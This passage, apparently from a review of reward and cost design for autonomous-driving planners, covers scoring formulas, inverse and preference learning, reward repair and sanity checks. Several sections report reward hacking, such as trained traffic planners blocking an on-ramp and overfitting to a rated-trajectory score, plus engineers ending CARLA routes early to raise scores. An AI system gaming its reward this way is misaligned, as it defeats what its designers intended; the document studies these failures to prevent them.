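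GRPO and Dr. GRPO differ in how they compare trajectories proposed for the same scene. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each trajectory's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.02 in an easy scene and 0.4 in a hard turn, where some trajectories crash and others succeed. After the division, beating the average by 0.02 in the easy scene counts as much as beating it by 0.4 in the hard turn. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so beating the average by 0.4 in the hard turn counts twenty times as much.

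Rawal and colleagues found that a weak planner produces many groups with widely varying rewards. GRPO mostly improved driving in scenes the planner already handled well, while Dr. GRPO also improved sharp turns and lane changes. This explains why the score rose, but not why unscored behaviour also improved.

Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the low starting score, which left more room for improvement. The imitation-trained version of NoRD often failed the basic gates, and learning to stay on the road probably also teaches a planner to stay on the correct side of it. In Karwowski and colleagues' geometric account, a planner far from the limits of what is achievable can raise the proxy and the true reward together.

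The results fit this explanation. After training, NoRD's PDMS was still below the imitation scores of the other planners in the comparison. Its direction compliance rose to 96.3, still slightly below ReCogDrive 2B's, which fell to 96.7. With further training, NoRD might reach a point where gains in PDMS reduce compliance, but nobody has tested this.

Component scores can also be misleading. NoRD's progress score rose by 9 points because more of its plans passed the safety gates, even though the planner drove slightly slower and planned shorter paths. A plan that fails a gate receives no progress score, and the share of plans that passed rose from 81.7% to 92.3%. Among the plans that passed, the average progress score stayed at about 85.

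The way NoRD builds its plans may also explain why they did not become more jagged under training. It joins half-second segments from a fixed vocabulary of 2,048, which Rawal and colleagues made by clustering recorded trajectories. Training can change which segments NoRD chooses, but it can't create segments unlike anything in the recordings. Plan-R1 also uses a fixed vocabulary, and its planned paths became steadier, although its training included a separate penalty for departing from the imitation planner.

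Zhu and colleagues regard the vocabulary as only a possible explanation. Testing it would require training the same planner with and without the vocabulary from the same starting score. They used only released planners and retrained none, so their confidence intervals cover variation between scenes but not between training runs. A second training run of NoRD or Qwen-Drive might have produced different side effects.

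### Ending the route early in CARLA

Engineers can exploit a score without training a planner on it. Version 2.0 of the CARLA leaderboard ranked planners by the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor. According to *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each collision with a pedestrian multiplied the factor by 0.5, each collision with a vehicle by 0.6 and each red light the planner ran by 0.7.

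Route completion grows in proportion to distance, while repeated multiplication shrinks the penalty factor exponentially. On a long route, a planner that keeps making mistakes eventually loses more by driving on than it gains. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, calculated the best place to stop. If infractions multiply the penalty factor by I for every kilometre driven, the expected score after x kilometres of a route of length L is

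100 · (x/L) · Iˣ,

which is highest at x = −1/ln I. They estimated I at 0.43 for their own planner, which gives a best stopping distance of 1.18 km on routes averaging more than 10 km.

Zimmerlin and colleagues programmed the planner to stop after 1.5 km. On the official validation routes, its average route completion fell from 69% to 11%, but its driving score rose from 1.0 to 5.1. They state that this gain reflects no improvement in driving. Stopping early raises the score only if the route is longer than the best stopping distance, so it would not have helped the same planner on another CARLA benchmark with routes of about 150 m.

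The winner of the 2024 competition's camera and sensor track did the same. *CarLLaVA* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports scores of 3.9 when the planner stopped at 1,300 m, 4.5 at 1,800 m, 6.9 at 2,100 m and 6.4 at 2,400 m. Repeated submissions averaged about 5.8 at both 2,100 m and 2,400 m, so the difference between those two scores was noise. The planner stopped only once it was steering nearly straight, to avoid being hit by other vehicles in the middle of an intersection.

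The organisers of the CARLA Leaderboard confirmed the problem when they announced version 2.1, which took effect in March 2025. Participants had found that stopping partway could beat attempting the full route, which the organisers considered against the spirit of the competition. They blamed the exponential penalty and replaced it. The CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the new penalty factor as

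P = 1/(1 + Σ c · n),

where n is the number of infractions of each type and c is its coefficient, such as 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for hitting a vehicle. The first collision with a pedestrian still halves the score, but later ones reduce it by less than half.

The table compares the two formulas for a planner that hits one vehicle per kilometre on a 10 km route.

| Distance driven | Old score | New score |
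|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 5 km | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| 10 km | 0.6 | 12.5 |

Under the new formula, a planner that makes mistakes at a steady rate always scores higher by continuing to drive. The drawback is that each further collision lowers the score by a smaller percentage. A tenth collision with a pedestrian would have halved the old score, but it lowers the new one by only 9%.

The new formula can still favour stopping when infractions are unevenly spread along the route. A planner that has completed 90% of a route without an infraction, and expects to hit a vehicle in the last stretch, would score 90 by stopping and 59 by driving on. Most people would also want it to stop.

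## How terms and weights are chosen

The CARLA organisers changed their formula after seeing how competitors had exploited it. Most designers of planning costs work in a similar way. They choose some terms, guess the weights, run the planner in a simulator or on the road, and adjust the weights until the driving looks right. Other methods derive the weights, or the whole cost, from recorded driving or from people's judgements.

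### Trial and error

Knox and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published driving rewards. Eight teams described how they had designed theirs, and all eight had used trial and error. Each had started with a weighted sum, trained a planner on it, and changed the terms or weights until the planner learned to drive satisfactorily.

This process catches large errors, which may be why Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the published rewards. It can miss smaller flaws. One team that trained cars in a racing game reported that the cars did not take the best line, partly because the reward kept them in the middle of the track.

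The main drawback is that the designer fits the reward to one learner at one stage of training. Suppose a completed drive earns 10 points, standing still earns 0, and a planner early in training crashes on half its drives. With a collision penalty of 1,000, it learns to stand still. The designer has to cut the penalty below 10 before driving earns more on average than standing still. But with a penalty that low, a drive with a 50% chance of a crash will always have a higher expected reward than staying parked, however skilled the planner later becomes.

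Knox and colleagues recommend setting the collision penalty according to the risk people would accept. If a planner can't learn with that penalty, the designer can start with a smaller one and raise it to its final value as the driving improves.

Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers usually train the final planner for longer than the ones they used for tuning, so the reward may have effects that nobody saw while choosing it. Comparing rewards under only one training set-up can mislead too. In the CARLA experiments by Jaeger and colleagues, a team that compared the two rewards only at the smaller mini-batch size would have chosen the wrong one for the larger size. Tuning favours the learning algorithm the designer used at the time, which makes later comparisons with other algorithms unfair.

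Knox and colleagues consider trial and error appropriate in two cases. Designers may use it to tune a shaping reward that they keep separate from the true reward. They may also revise the true reward if watching the planner changes their idea of what good driving is. The second case would justify adding a clearance term after seeing a car squeeze past a parked van, but not cutting the collision penalty to get a car moving.

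### The case for hand-written costs

People can read and audit a hand-written cost, and change one term at a time. After the Tempe crash, investigators could state exactly how hard Uber's software was allowed to brake, and Uber could raise the jerk limit without retraining anything. A network that had learned when to brake from examples would have had no such number to find or change.

A designer can read every term and still not foresee how the terms will behave in combination. In the parked-van example, raising the comfort weight tenfold made the car pass the van more closely. But a designer who notices this can trace it to the comfort term and calculate how far to lower the weight.

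The exact weights may matter less than the choice of terms. Distelzweig and colleagues varied the weights of their game-theoretic planner on a set of difficult nuPlan scenarios and found that the score changed only slightly. Removing a term lowered the score noticeably, and removing the progress term lowered it most. Removing the collision terms hurt performance more on lane changes in dense traffic, where the car interacts more with other vehicles.

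Distelzweig and colleagues kept the weights within ratios they considered reasonable, never giving comfort more weight than progress, so it does not follow that any weights would work. Their published settings also apply the same penalty of 1.5 to a predicted collision and to coming too close. It would be absurd to treat the two as equally bad on the road, but the planner still scored well, probably because few scenarios forced it to choose between them.

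### Inverse reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and finds behaviour that raises it. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recorded behaviour and looks for a reward or cost that would explain it. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) uses the common maximum-entropy version, which assumes that the probability of a driver choosing a trajectory is proportional to

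e^(−cost),

where the cost is a weighted sum of features such as acceleration and distance from other cars. The method chooses the weights that make the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. If drivers in the recordings accelerate more gently than the current weights predict, the weight on acceleration goes up. The fit is complete when the predicted average of every feature matches the recorded one.

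Suppose the three ways of dealing with the parked van are the only ones available. With the original weights, their costs are 4.02 for squeezing past, 1.18 for moving out and 4.80 for waiting. The model predicts that 92% of drivers move out, 5% squeeze past and 2% wait. Multiplying all the weights by ten would not change a planner's choice, but in this model it would raise the share who move out to nearly 100%. The overall size of the weights therefore reflects how consistently drivers choose the option with the lowest cost.

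Suppose that in the recordings 70% of drivers move out, 20% squeeze past and 10% wait. Weights of 1.44 for clearance, 0 for acceleration and 0.27 for delay reproduce these shares, but so do weights of 3.01, 1 and 0.47. Nobody could tell from this scene alone whether drivers care about sideways acceleration. Inverse reinforcement learning needs recordings of varied situations, in which the features don't always rise and fall together.

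Calculating the probabilities also requires a sum over the infinitely many trajectories the driver could have chosen. Rosbach, in a PhD thesis on automating what experts usually do by hand, makes the calculation feasible by using the candidates that the planner already samples. A later method in the thesis predicts a different reward function for each situation, so the weights can differ between a motorway and a car park.

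Fitting weights doesn't determine which terms belong in the cost. *Analyzing the suitability of cost functions* (Naumann et al., 2020) addresses that question. One can add a term and check whether the cost fits the recordings better. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* did this with a term that penalises inconvenience to other drivers. On recordings of American motorway traffic, the cost with this courtesy term reproduced human driving more accurately. An extra term can hardly worsen the fit to the recordings used to set the weights, so recordings held back for testing would provide the strongest evidence.

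*Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) compared fitted weights with weights an expert had tuned by hand, using the same prediction module for both. The planner with fitted weights chose plans that were significantly more human-like. Maximum-entropy fitting did only marginally better than an older method called maximum-margin, so fitting the weights mattered more than which fitting method was used. However, the comparison favours the fitted weights because inverse reinforcement learning optimises for resemblance to human drivers. It doesn't show that the plans were safer or more comfortable.

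The proxy here is the probability of what people did, including their bad habits. The human drivers in nuPlan often broke the speed limit, so a cost fitted to them would penalise speeding too little. Most methods also assume a single cost function for all the drivers in a dataset, as Sun, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Expressing Diverse Human Driving Behavior with Probabilistic Rewards and Online Inference*. If half the drivers consistently leave 1 m and the other half 2 m, such a method may treat them all as careless drivers aiming for 1.5 m. Sun and colleagues instead learn a distribution of cost functions, and the driving styles they extracted matched those that participants in a user study perceived.

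Good demonstrations are also expensive. *Test-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Scenario-Based Testing*, by Fischer, Werling and colleagues, replaces demonstrations with the scenario tests that engineers use to validate driving behaviour. This avoids copying drivers' habits, but the resulting cost function can reflect only what the tests check.

### Rewarding closeness to a recorded driver

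Another way to use recordings is to reward a planner directly for staying close to the recorded driver. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, do this with a small network that controls steering and acceleration. Unlike in behaviour cloning, the car drives on from wherever its own actions have taken it, so it learns to recover from its mistakes. The reward at each step is

r = a · e^(−b·δ/κ) + (1 − a) · e^(−c·Δv),

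where δ is the distance between the car and the recorded driver's position at that moment, κ is how far the recorded driver moved in the last step, and Δv is the difference in speed. The constants a, b and c are set by hand. An episode ends with a fixed penalty if the car leaves the road, hits something or strays too far from the recording.

Other road users repeat their recorded movements during training. If they reacted to the car, the recorded driver's actions might no longer be the right ones to copy. For example, a driver who braked for a merging car would be a poor guide if that car now held back.

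Canevaro and colleagues compared four ways of training the same network. One, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, learns a reward during training by trying to distinguish the planner's driving from the human's. Another, the mixed method, alternates between behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning with safety rewards. The table gives the nuPlan scores for each method.

| Training method | Recorded traffic | Reactive traffic |
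|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 53.6 | 32.4 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | 51.7 | 58.7 |
| Mixed cloning and reinforcement learning | 77.2 | 78.1 |
| Closeness reward | 90.4 | 86.5 |

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning was unstable on nuPlan even after Canevaro and colleagues added measures to stabilize it, so its low score may be due more to training difficulty than to a bad choice of objective. In reactive traffic, the closeness reward also beat the best previous imitation planner, which scored 83.3. PDM-Closed scores 92 on the same test, but the comparison left it out because it is rule-based.

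The results depended heavily on how the reward measured closeness. When Canevaro and colleagues replaced the formula above with the raw distance, the score in reactive traffic fell from 86.5 to 47.6. Removing the speed term instead lowered the score only to 84.9.

Dividing by κ makes the reward more tolerant at high speed. Suppose the simulator takes ten steps a second and b is 1. If the recorded driver is travelling at 14 m/s, a half-metre error keeps 70% of the position reward, but at 2 m/s the same error keeps only 8%. This is sensible for errors along the road, where a small difference in speed soon adds up to a large distance, but less so for the gap to a cyclist, because cyclists want more room when cars pass faster.

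The formula also treats every direction alike, so it penalises passing half a metre closer to the cyclist than the recorded driver did and passing half a metre farther away equally. Canevaro and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the demonstrations, and they show examples of the trained planner overshooting turns, braking late and missing gaps in traffic.

### Learning from preferences

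People struggle to score drives consistently but can often say which of two is better. Preference learning fits a reward to such choices. The usual Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that someone prefers trajectory A to trajectory B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the total reward of a trajectory. If A's reward is higher by 1, the model predicts that people choose A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. Training adjusts the reward until these predictions fit the choices people made. The reward can be a weighted sum or a neural network.

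The model infers how much a difference matters from how often people disagree about it, which is a problem when they all agree. Nearly everyone would prefer a smooth ride to a jerky one, and a jerky ride to hitting a pedestrian. Both choices look equally decisive, so they can't show that avoiding the pedestrian matters thousands of times more than a smooth ride. Choices between a certain delay and a small risk of a crash would be more informative, but people may judge small risks badly.

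The reward also reflects only what the judges could see. Someone watching a short clip from above can tell that a car passed close to a cyclist, but cannot feel the jerk or know what was hidden behind a van.

### The Rater Feedback Score

Waymo, a self-driving car company, released a driving dataset in which people rated up to three trajectories for each scene. The Rater Feedback Score measures how well a planner's trajectory matches the ones they rated highly. It is based on the planned position at 3 and 5 seconds. A plan inside an accepted box around a rated trajectory receives that trajectory's rating, and a plan outside the box scores lower the farther away it is. If several rated trajectories apply, the best result counts.

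Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to use this score as a training reward but identified two gaps that a planner could exploit. One is that the score is based only on the moments at 3 and 5 seconds. Between those times, a car could swerve a metre to the side and back, reaching a lateral acceleration of about 5 m/s², without lowering its score.

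The other gap comes from counting only the best match. In each training scene, the planner can learn to copy whichever highly rated trajectory is easiest and ignore the information in the other ratings. It may then perform well in the training scenes but not in new ones.

Lu and colleagues changed the score for training and kept the original for evaluation. The training version checks the position at every second from 1 to 5, and replaces the best match with a weighted average. At each of these times the score is

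Σ wᵢ · yᵢ · dᵢ, with wᵢ = e^(k·yᵢ)/Σ e^(k·yⱼ),

where yᵢ is the rating of trajectory i, dᵢ measures how closely the plan matches it, and k determines how strongly the average favours high ratings. The weights depend only on the ratings, so the planner can't change them by moving towards one trajectory.

The weighted average may create a new problem by scoring a plan that hits an obstacle above one that avoids it. Suppose raters give 9 to passing the obstacle on the left and 9 to passing it on the right. A plan that matches one side exactly and the other not at all scores 4.5. A plan that goes straight down the middle hits the obstacle, but if it matches both sides with a d of 0.6, it scores 5.4. Under the original rule, the middle plan would still score 5.4, but passing on either side would score 9. Whether this problem occurs in practice depends on how quickly d falls with distance.

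Lu and colleagues trained planners with GRPO on 338 sequences and tested them on another 100. For each scene, the planner proposed two trajectories for each of eight manoeuvres, such as turning left or slowing down. The score before this training was 7.696, and recorded human drives scored 8.13.

| How the ratings combine | Seconds checked | Best test score |
|---|---|---|
| Best match (original) | 3 and 5 | 7.990 |
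| Best match | 1 to 5 | 7.965 |
| Weighted average, k = 1 | 3 and 5 | 8.147 |
| Weighted average, k = 1 | 1 to 5 | 8.130 |
| Weighted average, k = 0.3 | 1 to 5 | 8.211 |
| Plain average | 1 to 5 | 7.834 |

The improvement came from the weighted average, and checking more moments made almost no difference. But the test used the original score, which measures only the 3- and 5-second marks, so it could not show whether the planner had stopped swerving between those times. Lu and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on the same 100 sequences, which makes all these results somewhat optimistic.

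In another run, all the proposals for a scene followed the one manoeuvre a classifier had predicted. The test score peaked at 7.864 and then declined, while the score on the training sequences kept rising to 8.156. Lu and colleagues call this the standard signature of reward hacking, in which a learner raises its reward without doing what the designer wanted. Memorising the 338 training sequences would produce the same pattern of scores.

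### Repairing a hand-written reward

Learning a reward entirely from preferences discards what the designer already knows and may require a large number of choices. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the hand-written reward and learn a correction to add to it. Their method, preference-based reward repair, goes through the following steps:

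1. Train a planner on the current reward.
2. Record how it drives, and how a reference policy drives in the same task.
3. Ask people which trajectory in each pair they prefer.
4. Fit the correction to all the choices collected so far, add it to the original reward, and start again.

People compare the behaviour that the current reward produces with that of the reference policy, which doesn't have to be good. Their choices therefore concentrate on what the planner has learned to exploit.

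More than one correction can match people's choices. PDMS, for example, gives squeezing past the parked van a score of 1 and moving out 0.95. If people prefer moving out, the correction could either raise its score or lower the score for squeezing past. The method favours lowering the score of the rejected trajectory, on the assumption that hand-written rewards go wrong mostly by overrating some behaviour. It also favours a correction close to zero where the original reward already agrees with people's choices. Both preferences weaken over successive rounds, so the method can still raise scores that were too low.

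Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks in which a flawed reward produces bad behaviour. In one, a fleet of automated cars drives on a simulated motorway for 300 steps per run. The hand-written reward is the average speed of traffic, and planners trained on it block the on-ramp to stop other vehicles from joining and slowing traffic. The reference policy imitated a few examples of human driving.

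The repaired reward produced better traffic flow than the reference policy. However, traffic was the only one of the four tasks in which repair at no stage significantly beat every alternative. After two rounds of correction, the repaired reward did about as well on traffic as a reward learned entirely from preferences, while on the other three tasks it did clearly better. Each result is an average over only three training runs.

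The choices in these experiments came from a program that knew the true reward and added random errors. Real people might disagree systematically, or overlook a blocked ramp while watching the fast-moving cars. The method also corrects only behaviour that appears in the comparisons. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained for longer on the repaired rewards, performance held or improved in traffic and in a pandemic task, but eventually declined in a blood glucose control task. A repaired reward is still a proxy, and further optimisation can uncover errors that the comparisons missed.

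### Vision-language reward models

A rule-based score needs an accurate description of the scene, including lane boundaries and the positions of other road users. Vision-language models, which process images and text together, could judge a trajectory from a camera image alone and consider things that are hard to express as a formula. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReward*, trained such a model with about a billion parameters.

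They collected recorded trajectories from NAVSIM's training scenes and added others from planners and a library of motions so that the data included bad driving. Each trajectory received labels from three sources. A simulator computed the components of PDMS. A rule checked whether the trajectory's endpoint was close enough laterally to the recorded driver's, to test whether the car followed its route. A larger model from the Qwen family scored legality from the image, giving 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise.

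The finished model takes the front camera image, the car's speed and acceleration, the navigation command and the trajectory, then writes its reasoning and a set of scores. On 5,000 test samples, it was right about collisions 80.6% of the time and about staying in the drivable area 81.2% of the time. Without the written reasoning, these figures fell to 71.3% and 73.6%. It matched the legality labels in 97.6% of cases, but those labels come from Qwen, so this figure measures agreement with another model rather than with traffic law.

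The average error in the progress score was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a trajectory that passes both gates, an error that large changes PDMS by nearly 10 points out of 100. This may be one reason the model helped little in choosing between trajectories. When it chose among four trajectories from another planner, PDMS rose from 90.3 to 90.5, while a perfect choice would have reached 93.0.

The model was more useful as a training reward. Chen and colleagues trained a planner by imitation and then by reinforcement learning on Bench2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator. The model had learned only from recordings of real streets, so this also tested whether it would work in simulation.

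| Reward used after imitation | Driving score | Success rate (%) | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.2 | 14.5 | 42.9 |
| PDMS predicted by the model | 51.4 | 20.8 | 19.2 |
| PDMS computed by rules | 55.0 | 25.0 | 14.8 |
| Rule-based PDMS plus the model's route and legality scores | 57.1 | 27.2 | 11.4 |

The rule-based reward worked better than the model's prediction of it, so the predictions are mainly useful where scenes lack the detailed labels needed to compute PDMS. The best result came from combining the rules with the two scores that PDMS lacks. Even with a learned reward model, designers still have to choose weights for these scores.

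Comfort fell with every increase in the driving score. PDMS includes comfort, but nearly every plan passes that term, and neither of the added scores measures it. The combined reward therefore did little to favor smooth driving.

The model can account for context only where its training labels reflect it. None of its seven scores measures how much room a car leaves for others, so they reward moving out around the parked van no more than PDMS does. If moving out means crossing a solid line, the legality score penalizes it.

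## How a cost function is checked

Designers can make some checks on a planning cost with arithmetic alone, before any planner optimises it. Other checks compare the cost's rankings with people's choices or with planners' performance in closed-loop driving. Designers also have to check the cost again after optimisation, because the planner then produces trajectories unlike those they examined before.

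### Eight sanity checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for any reward or cost, whether written by hand or fitted to data. Failing any of the first five means the reward has a problem, while failing any of the last three is a warning. They applied the checks to rewards from 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020, and examined ten of them closely. The survey therefore reflects early practice in the field.

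| Check | Question for the designer | Survey result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Does the reward prescribe behaviour without a guarantee that this is harmless? | 13 of 19 used shaping; none of the 8 examined closely discussed a guarantee |
| 2. Preference ordering | Does the reward rank two drives as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Indifference point | How much crash risk does the reward accept? | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
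| 4. Learnable loopholes | Can a planner gain reward by behaving badly? | No catastrophic loopholes, one mild one |
| 5. Missing attributes | Does the reward leave out an outcome that matters? | All 10 did |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Do two terms count the same outcome? | No count given |
| 7. Trial and error | Did the designer tune the reward until one learner behaved well? | All 8 teams that described their method |
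| 8. Incomplete description | Does the publication omit part of the problem? | 9 of 10 did |

Redundancy can be hard to remove when two penalties only partly overlap. A collision penalty and a penalty for repair costs both count damage to the ego vehicle, but the first also covers harm to people and the second also covers wear from rough driving. The designer can split the collision penalty into harm to people, damage to other property and damage to the ego vehicle, then drop the last part because the repair penalty already counts it.

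The eighth check covers the reward, the length of a time step, the conditions that end an episode and the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. Any of these can change which behaviour is best. Descriptions of well-known scores can also be wrong. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) expands the EPDMS abbreviations HC and EC as "heading consistency" and "ego-centering", although the benchmark defines them as history comfort and extended comfort. A reader who relied on this description would think the score twice rewards staying in the middle of the lane.

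### Ranking two drives

To check preference ordering, the designer picks two drives that nearly everyone would rank the same way and calculates the total reward for each. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. They could estimate both totals for nine reward functions, and seven of those gave the higher total to the car that crashed.

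The reward published with the CARLA simulator gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts only 0.00002 points for the worst possible collision damage. Moving completely into the other lane loses another 2 points. On a 1 km route, Knox and colleagues estimate that crashing halfway earns 501 points, staying parked earns 0 and arriving earns 1,003. Apart from the lost progress, a crash therefore takes away about as many points as the car earns by driving two metres.

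The result of this check can depend on the length of the route. Suppose a car earns one point per metre and loses 400 points for a collision. Crashing halfway along a 500 m route scores −150, which is correctly below the score of 0 for staying parked. Crashing halfway along a 1 km route scores +100, which wrongly ranks it above staying parked. A designer who uses a fixed penalty should therefore test it on the longest route the car will drive.

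A time penalty can cause a similar error. Another reward in the survey subtracts one point per second and ten points for a collision, which also ends the episode. If an obstacle blocks the road, waiting for more than ten seconds loses more points than driving into it. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute this failure to how such rewards define progress and add up their terms.

These calculations leave out discounting, although nearly all the researchers used it in training. They show which drives score highest under the written reward, but not that the trained planners crashed because crashing scored higher.

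The same method works on a single term. Suppose one car always stops halfway along its route, while another completes half its trips and never starts the rest. Both complete 50% of their routes on average, so a term that rewards the share of the route completed scores them equally. Knox and colleagues would rather use the second car, since it would never leave them stranded partway.

### How much risk a cost accepts

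A reward can be lower for a crash than for staying parked and still make setting off the better choice when far too many trips end in a crash. Knox and colleagues measure this by calculating an indifference point, the chance of success at which setting off and staying parked have the same expected reward.

Suppose a successful drive earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0 and a crash costs 90. If p is the chance of success, the two choices are equal when

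10p − 90(1 − p) = 0,

which gives p = 0.9, or nine successful drives for every crash. On a 10 km route, the successful drives cover 90 km. If the crash happens halfway, the last drive adds another 5 km, so the reward accepts one crash every 95 km. In general, the distance per crash is

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) · L,

where L is the length of the route. For any planner that drives farther than this between crashes, the reward favours driving over staying parked.

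A designer can also start from an acceptable crash rate and work out the penalty. To require a million kilometres between crashes on the same route, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 90 points to about a million. With the original points and a 1 km route, a crash every 9.5 km would be acceptable under the reward, because the car would collect its 10 points every kilometre, ten times as often as before.

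Rewarding progress by distance avoids this dependence. If staying parked scores zero, driving breaks even with it when the points earned between crashes equal the collision penalty. The accepted distance per crash is therefore the penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. With a penalty of 90 points and a reward of 1 point per kilometre, it is 90 km on any route.

Only two of the surveyed rewards ranked all three outcomes correctly. The one in *LeTS-Drive*, a paper on driving through crowds, allowed a crash every 1.02 km. The other, for crossing intersections with a blocked view, allowed one every 0.11 km. The appendix by Knox and colleagues lists the crash total for *LeTS-Drive* as −515.71, but the formula gives about −2,342, the value that leads to 1.02 km.

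Knox and colleagues compared these distances with American crash statistics. By their estimate, a planner that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would be acceptable even under the stricter reward. The comparison is rough because the human figures count only collisions reported to the police, and the estimate for drunk teenagers multiplies the ordinary teenage rate by 37. Also, one of the nine rewards was written for a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. But errors in the human figures would have to be enormous to change the conclusion.

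PDMS, which is newer than the rewards in the survey, passes the ordering check, but its indifference point is much less reassuring. In the parked-van example, that point is a 42% chance of a collision, or 1.4 successful plans per crash. Each successful plan covers 40 m at 10 m/s, so if PDMS were used as a training reward, its indifference point would be one crash every 76 m. Planners trained on PDMS crash far less often than that, because avoiding a crash still raises the score.

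Converting the terms into money is another way to check the weights. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing the reward in a financial currency, partly because governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, the earlier collision penalty of 1,000, equal to 28 minutes of delay, is worth about $9. If one collision in a hundred killed someone, the deaths alone would cost an average of $116,000 per collision, and the penalty would have to be about 12.5 million to match.

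### What a later review found

In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues found that most of the rewards they reviewed simply added up their terms, and that none adapted to the driving context. They list nine publications that left out comfort entirely. They did not repeat the crash calculations, so they give no newer figure to compare with the seven out of nine. Both surveys include the CARLA and *LeTS-Drive* rewards, so the later one is only partly independent evidence.

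Abouelazm and colleagues found only one method for validating a driving reward, the set of eight checks. They consider it hard to apply by hand, particularly the search for loopholes. A person can compare a crash with a parked car, but can't go through every situation in which a planner might gain reward by driving badly. They suggest starting from software that generates or modifies traffic scenarios until a planner fails. That could automate the search for failures, but someone would still have to decide whether the reward or the planner caused them.

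### Comparing a score with people's choices

*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested EPDMS on driving decisions where the better choice is not obvious. It first scored NAVSIM's human drivers, who averaged 0.90 out of 1 on the test scenes. They received full marks for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but only 0.87 for both progress and lane keeping.

Song and colleagues argue that trained drivers should get perfect scores if EPDMS reflects expert preferences. This standard is too strict, because even trained drivers make mistakes and the progress term compares them with a planner whose settings favour haste. The low-scoring scenes are better evidence of whether EPDMS reflects those preferences. Song and colleagues found that drivers in these scenes had often moved over slightly to pass a stopped vehicle or slowed down for a good reason.

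The dataset contains 5,730 pairs of trajectories, of which 1,166 form the test set. Each pair contains the human driver's trajectory and one from a fixed vocabulary. The two differ only in progress and, in some pairs, lane keeping.

| Type of pair | Human trajectory | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Lane against progress | Fails lane keeping, progress of at least 0.88 | Passes lane keeping, progress at least 0.2 lower |
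| Mirror pair | Passes lane keeping, progress of at most 0.75 | Fails lane keeping, progress at least 0.2 higher |
| Progress only | Progress of at most 0.75 | Progress at least 0.2 higher |

The mirror pairs prevent a judge from succeeding by always choosing the trajectory that leaves the lane. An annotator preferred the human's trajectory in 91.7% of the test pairs involving lane keeping, including mirror pairs, and in 60.4% of the progress-only pairs. The human drivers seem to have had good reasons for leaving or keeping to their lane, but sometimes no good reason for driving more slowly.

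EPDMS agreed with the annotator in only 41.4% of the test pairs, which is worse than chance. Song and colleagues chose pairs on which they expected it to fail, so this figure doesn't show how often it errs in ordinary traffic. In the progress-only pairs, EPDMS always favours the faster trajectory, so it agreed with the annotator only in the 39.6% of pairs where the annotator did too. In the lane-keeping pairs, EPDMS gives progress a weight of 5 and lane keeping a weight of 2, so it favours the trajectory that stays in lane unless that trajectory's progress score is more than 0.4 lower.

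The comparison also appears to leave out EPDMS's filter, which waives a component when the human driver scores zero on it. With the filter on, no human trajectory could have failed lane keeping. In the first type of pair, the alternative would have lost its advantage, and the human trajectory would have scored higher because it made more progress. The filtered score would probably have matched the annotator's choices more often.

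The test labels are the weakest part of the study. One author labelled the whole test set and discarded pairs too ambiguous to judge. No one else labelled it, so nobody knows how often another expert would have disagreed. This makes the percentages uncertain, but a single pair that people clearly rank opposite to a score is enough to show a flaw in that score. One published example resembles the parked van. The human moves left to leave more room, but EPDMS gives a higher score to a slower trajectory that stays in lane.

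Song and colleagues also trained a vision-language model to choose between the trajectories. It agreed with the annotator in 76.0% of test pairs, compared with 55.2% for GPT-5 without special training. However, always picking the human's trajectory would have produced agreement in 78.2%. The order of the trajectories was random, but a model might still learn to recognise recorded driving without learning what made it better. This is a particular concern because the human's trajectory was labelled as better by default in the lane-keeping training pairs. GPT-5 labelled the other training pairs, and it agreed with the annotator in 82% of the corresponding test pairs.

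When Song and colleagues swapped the order of the two trajectories in each pair, their model changed its choice 18% of the time. The model also isn't given a sequence of images, so it can make errors when a traffic light changes. Such a model could help find scenes worth showing to people, but it can't yet replace those people.

### Comparing a score with closed-loop driving

An open-loop score takes much less computation than a closed-loop one, so developers want to know whether it predicts how a planner drives. Dauner and colleagues compared the two on the nuPlan benchmark in 2023. Its open-loop score measures how closely a planner's forecast matches the human driver's positions and headings over eight seconds.

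| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |

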